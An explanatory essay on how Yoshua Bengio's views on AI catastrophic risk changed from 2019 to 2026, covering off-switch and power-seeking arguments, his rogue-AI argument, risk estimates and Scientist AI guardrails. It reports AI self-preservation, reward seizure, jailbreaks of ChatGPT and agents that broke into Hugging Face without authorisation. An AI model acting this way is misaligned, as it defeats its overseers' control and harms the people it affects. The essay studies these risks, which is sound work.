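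This is a fair criticism of the coffee example, which proves only that one goal in one situation leads to a bad result. A rough calculation shows what Turner was looking for. Suppose a robot could end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and its goal is equally likely to favour any of them. Then nine goals out of ten give it a reason to stay on.

Turner went on to prove results of this general kind, but they don't settle the matter, because engineers don't choose goals at random and the early results concerned machines that always act optimally, which real machines don't. On his site, turntrout, he now calls the assumption of optimality a misleading way to think about alignment and prefers a later paper that might apply to realistic training. *What power seeking theorems do not show*, by Thorstad, criticizes the use of such theorems to argue that AI may soon threaten humanity's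 existence. These criticisms weaken Bengio's position less than Russell's or LeCun's, since he had said only that the problem might be soluble and that nobody could be sure.

### Did he dismiss existential risk?

The case that Bengio dismissed this risk in 2019 rests mostly on earlier interviews. In 2018, Ford asked him about warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking of a superintelligent AI that keeps improving itself. The question did not involve human emotions, so it went well beyond the Terminator scenario. Bengio said "I'm not concerned about these things," called such scenarios science fiction, and thought they might distract from more pressing issues. In January 2016, Knight (2016) had asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* about AI that improves itself and becomes hard to control. Bengio was similarly unworried, answering that this was "not how AI is built these days" and that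 misuse worried him more.

By the autumn of 2019, however, he dismissed only the film version and thought the rest distant and uncertain. He told LeCun in the thread that the problem they were discussing was "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. He also endorsed Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about this problem, calling machines that do what people ask but not what they intend "a fundamental challenge for humanity". Cover endorsements tend to be generous, but this one describes Russell's argument accurately. It was in circulation by 10 October, when Turner (2019) quoted it in *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* and called Bengio a reasoned voice in the Facebook debate.

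He may have changed his mind between 2018 and 2019, perhaps because of Russell. But he had told Ford that it was fine for some people to study the question and that things might be different in a few decades, so the change was probably small. He was also likely to answer a question about Musk more briskly than he would argue with colleagues.

The public mostly saw the brisk answers. The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reported the debate as one between LeCun and Russell and did not mention Bengio. Even his more careful view did not put loss of control among his main worries. He wrote in the thread that it was not too early to start thinking about these issues, but he did not say he would work on them himself.

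## What changed in 2023, and what stayed the same?

Bengio read and evaluated a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, but it did not change what he worked on. He explained why in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. The book made him more aware that superhuman AI might threaten humanity's existence. He understood the argument, but "had not fully digested what it meant emotionally" for him and his career. At the time, he still thought AI research was on a good course and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

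OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had surprised and impressed him. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was clearly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he thought deep learning most lacked. He suspected that OpenAI had kept the basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training or better data. In 2019 he had expected new architectures to be necessary, so this much progress without one suggested that less time was left than he had assumed. He had also spent over two years on his own method for closing the gap in reasoning, and now had to ask what would happen if it worked.

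In March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in developing more powerful AI systems. Two months later, he and Hinton endorsed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun publicly disagreed with both, as Bengio acknowledged in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023).

He has since told the story more dramatically. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to researchers, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", and that when ChatGPT came out the "cognitive dissonance became too much". The 2023 essay describes a concern that grew gradually over a winter and a spring. The essay is probably more reliable, because he wrote it within months of the change, while the letter was meant to persuade people to leave their jobs, and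 a story about a sudden decision is more persuasive.

Bengio was too hard on himself in one respect in his 2023 essay. He wrote that he had been looking the other way on misuse as well as on catastrophe, but he had repeatedly warned about misuse in his 2019 interviews. He may have meant that he never connected misuse with his own research, since he also wrote that it had never crossed his mind that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some code should not be in everyone's hands.

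### How soon?

In the August essay, Bengio moved his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, published in June, gives the old range as 20 to 100 years and the new one as 5 to 20, but for superhuman AI and with 95% confidence. A harder target should take longer, and greater confidence should need a wider range, so these figures are rough judgements and the exact percentages are unreliable.

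His memory of the old range also differs from what he said at the time. In June 2019 he told Takahashi that it could be ten years or 100, which would be between 2029 and 2119. The new range runs from 2028 to 2043. The earliest date barely changed, but the new range no longer included the reassuring possibility of another seventy years or so. He may, however, have thought ten years very unlikely in 2019.

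Bengio expected misuse of AI to become dangerous before loss of control did. In written comments to an American advisory committee on AI, he estimated that direct threats to democracy and national security could arrive in one to three years, and loss of control "maybe in as little as 5 years", with great uncertainty.

### The argument about rogue AI

Bengio set out his reasoning in May 2023 in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He defined a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. The argument has two hypotheses and three claims:

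- **Hypothesis 1.** Human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines.
- **Hypothesis 2.** A computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because computers have other advantages.
- **Claim 1.** People could therefore build a superintelligent AI that acts on its own to achieve goals. Training by reward already produces goal-directed systems of limited ability.
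- **Claim 2.** Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
- **Claim 3.** People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles of superintelligence.

He had already accepted the first hypothesis in 2019. The second rests largely on how fast computers can share what they learn. Copies of a program can each study different material and then pool the results, whereas people have to talk, at about 39 bits a second according to the August essay. At that speed, dictating a network's 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, would take about 1,300 years.

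Bengio answered two objections. The first was that harm is possible but not certain, and that engineers may learn to align such systems. He agreed, but replied that nobody yet knew how, and that a large difference in power could make a slight misalignment serious. The second was that perhaps nobody will build a rogue AI, even though somebody could. He agreed with that too, then described how one might arise.

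These concessions show how little the three claims establish. Claim 2 is nearly true by definition, since a potentially rogue AI is defined as one that *could* do great harm, and claim 3 adds only that alignment might fail. Anyone who accepts both hypotheses will find the conclusion hard to avoid, but won't learn from it how likely a catastrophe is.

The simplest route to disaster is that somebody who knows how to build a powerful AI tells it to kill people. Bengio did not trust built-in rules to prevent this, because people had found ways round ChatGPT's restrictions within months. An AI might also do harm by misunderstanding a request or adopting a harmful intermediate goal. If asked to fix climate change, for example, it might design a virus that kills much of humanity. It might also seize control of its own reward and then prioritise protecting that reward over everything else. Competition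 between companies or armies would favour more autonomous systems.

Only some of these routes depend on Russell's theory. A murderer using a powerful tool is the kind of misuse Bengio had feared in 2019, but with a much better tool, so his old worry led fairly directly to the new one.

### Putting numbers on it

In the FAQ, Bengio suggested that experts estimate the probabilities of four statements, all assuming no relevant change in regulation:

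- **A.** Within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B.** If A is true, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- **D.** If A happens and then B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then roughly PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD), where the middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C comes true. The values in the table below are all invented. With those in the top row, the chance that neither B nor C comes true is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the chance of at least one is 0.8. The risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4%.

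| Case | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Nobody wants a catastrophe | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.5% |
| Weaker defences | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Slow progress, strong defences | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.08% |

Removing every malicious person from the example cuts the risk by less than half, because accidents remain. The quality of the defences makes a large difference and is probably the hardest thing to estimate. The defences have to work every time. If they stop 99 attempts in 100, the chance that they stop all of 100 independent attempts is 37%.

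Bengio proposed averaging the result over the experts' different answers. If half of them chose the third row and half the last, the average would be about 10%, almost all of it from the worried half. This is a good reason not to wait for agreement before taking precautions. But if the worried half are badly wrong, the average will be too.

He added that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. If everyone with access is equally likely to cause trouble, then with the starting values the middle part falls from 0.8 to about 0.0016, and the risk from 4% to about 0.008%. This helps explain his new opposition to sharing the code and weights of the most powerful general systems.

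### What carried over from 2019

| Subject | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Ban killer robots by treaty | Still ban them; a rogue AI might also use them |
| Misuse | Mostly by governments and companies | Also by terrorists, criminals or one person with a powerful model |
| Power | Gathers in a few companies; helps rulers keep control | The same, and control of superhuman AI would bring unprecedented power |
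| Regulation | National laws and treaties | Also licensing, audits and limits on autonomous systems |
| Timing of human-level AI | Ten years or 100; nobody knows | 5 to 20 years |
| Loss of control | Probably not near, but hard to rule out | A possible threat to human existence, needing urgent work |
| Open access to code | Not questioned, by his later account | Not for the most dangerous systems |

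Bengio also remained concerned about surveillance. In the September essay, he warned that governments could use cameras, monitoring of online discussion, and AI-driven policing and weapons to strengthen their hold on power. He also gave a new reason to fear dictators, arguing that people nobody can contradict are likely to make unsafe decisions about powerful AI.

His standard for acceptable risk changed too. In the Facebook debate he had only described how LeCun and Russell differed over how much risk to accept. By September 2023 he agreed with Russell, writing that "the tiniest probability of a major catastrophe" was unacceptable. Nobody can follow that rule literally, because slowing AI down might also carry a small chance of catastrophe, for instance if a reckless government got ahead. It makes more sense as a demand for much greater caution.

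Limiting access conflicts with Bengio's oldest concern, the concentration of power. The calculation above assumes that the few who keep access are no more dangerous than the many who lose it, but those few might be the people who most want power. Bengio warned that licences and limits on open code could leave a few labs with "dangerously excessive power".

His answer was a network of non-profit labs in several democracies, mostly funded by governments but independent of them. They would develop AI to defend people against rogue AI, keep much of the research secret, and accept a ban on using it for military or economic dominance. If one lab went wrong, the others would have systems of similar strength. This is more practical than the world authority he had discussed with Takahashi, but it still depends on governments paying for a very powerful technology and then not exploiting it. Secrecy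 would also make it hard for the public to check whether the ban was being followed.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many critics object that warnings about extinction take attention away from people AI is already harming. In the FAQ, Bengio called this "a very important point", but denied that anyone had to choose between the two concerns. He asked whether people should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. He also argued that both kinds of harm need much the same audits, tests and oversight, and that publicity about existential risk was speeding up regulation in general.

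The point about audits is good, since a regulator that can inspect a model for one danger can inspect it for others. But the remedies do not always overlap. Restricting open code may reduce the risk of a rogue AI while strengthening the companies whose present conduct the critics dislike.

Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* recounts a later criticism of Bengio by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic. At NeurIPS, a large AI conference, Bengio worried that future systems might deceive their makers and that their owners might sway public opinion. Reisner complained that Bengio did not mention the fake videos already swaying it, or meaningfully address the harm chatbots were doing to people's mental health. At the same conference, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci said that she kept hearing about "mass unemployment versus human extinction" and little in between.

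This is unfair as a description of Bengio's whole career, because he had warned about faked video in 2019, but it does identify a real change of emphasis. Most of the dangers he listed for Takahashi in 2019 were already visible, and by 2023 he talked more about ones that were years away. Those dangers became harder to call imaginary in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face without authorisation.

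### LeCun's disagreement

LeCun had not changed his mind. In 2023 he asked on Facebook for experts who did not believe in AI extinction threats to speak up, and he and Bengio argued again in the comments, according to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can’t agree on how dangerous it is*. In February 2026 both men were in Delhi for the India AI Impact Summit. LeCun, who had by then left his job as head of Meta's AI research, expressed doubt at the summit that superintelligence was near, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026).

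In *Safety vs Innovation?*, Daou (2026) compared the two men's positions that week. LeCun had argued that large language models were "dumber than a cat" and that making them bigger would not produce human-level intelligence. He wanted "objective-driven" AI with safety built into its architecture. Bengio feared that AI might escape human oversight and wanted stronger regulation and limits on open models. Daou, who heads the ethics organisation Globethics, concluded that both were right, avoiding the difficult question of what to do if safety requires going more slowly.

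Bengio himself had compared machines unfavourably with a cat in 2019. The comparison is reasonable when judging how well machines understand the physical world, but less relevant to how dangerous they are. A program that can break into computers or manipulate people can be dangerous without a cat's understanding of the physical world. Both men want engineers to design safety in from the start, but Bengio has come to prefer machines with no goals of their own.

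### AI without goals

In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio had already proposed AI that only tries to understand the world and answer questions, giving honest probabilities. If someone asked such a system whether jamming an off switch would be dangerous, it would estimate the chance of harm. Unlike Russell's coffee robot, it would not have the goal of delivering coffee, so it would have no reason to jam the switch itself.

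He also pointed out that a programmer could turn the system into an agent by writing a simple "wrapper" that repeatedly asks it what to do next to reach some goal and then carries out the answers, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. A safe design therefore doesn't help much unless laws or norms stop people from doing this. Companies have a strong motive to build agents, because agents can do more paid work.

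In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea, which he calls "Scientist AI". Even if agents are everywhere, Scientist AI could be useful as a guardrail that blocks an agent's next action if it estimates that the action is likely to do harm. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). In his October letter, Bengio wrote that he had never been more confident of a path to AI that stays under human control. He is recruiting for that project, so some optimism is to be expected.

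The Hugging Face breach gave Bengio a real example of what he feared. In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), he called such incidents a "real-world preview" of losing control. "Preview" is about right, because the agents did things nobody had authorised, but OpenAI could still investigate and disclose what had happened.

Two days later he discussed the causes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*. He wrote that when he says a system "seeks" something, he means a mechanism, not consciousness or human-like intent, which is consistent with his dismissal of the Terminator scenario. But he added that imitation may strengthen self-preservation, because models learn from human writing that is full of examples of it. In 2019 he had said that people were projecting their psychology into machines, but training on human writing gives machines some patterns of that psychology, even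 if they feel nothing.

### Who controls the machines?

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. The 2026 edition drew on 100 experts and runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, and covers deepfakes and job losses as well as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Daou's list of its eight main threats includes neither killer drones nor concentration of power. This doesn't mean Bengio had dropped those concerns, because the experts wrote the report jointly and it is about general-purpose AI, whereas a drone that hunts for faces can use a much narrower system.

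Power features prominently in his own writing. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context* (2024), Bengio asked who would control AGI "and to what ends" before asking whether anyone could control it at all. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025), he named three catastrophic risks: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control.

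In September 2026, Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had acted dangerously "against instructions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). He called for governments to license the most advanced AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio urges UN Security Council to license frontier AI*). By then he had become co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and he told UN News (2026) that the technology was outpacing governments' ability to adapt.

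At a summit in Copenhagen that year, he said the bad options for control were "a few CEOs" or "two governments", in remarks transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI power*. He expected economies to depend on AI within a few years as they now depend on oil, so that two countries could "call the shots". This is a better argument than his 2019 one about political advertising, because a supplier that can cut off something an economy needs has power without having to influence voters.

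Anyone can copy a published AI model, unlike an oilfield, so the quickest way to break a monopoly on AI would be to publish the best models. Bengio thinks that is too dangerous. His remaining option is to persuade other countries to build safe systems together, which is slower. So far, Canada and Germany have funded initial work.
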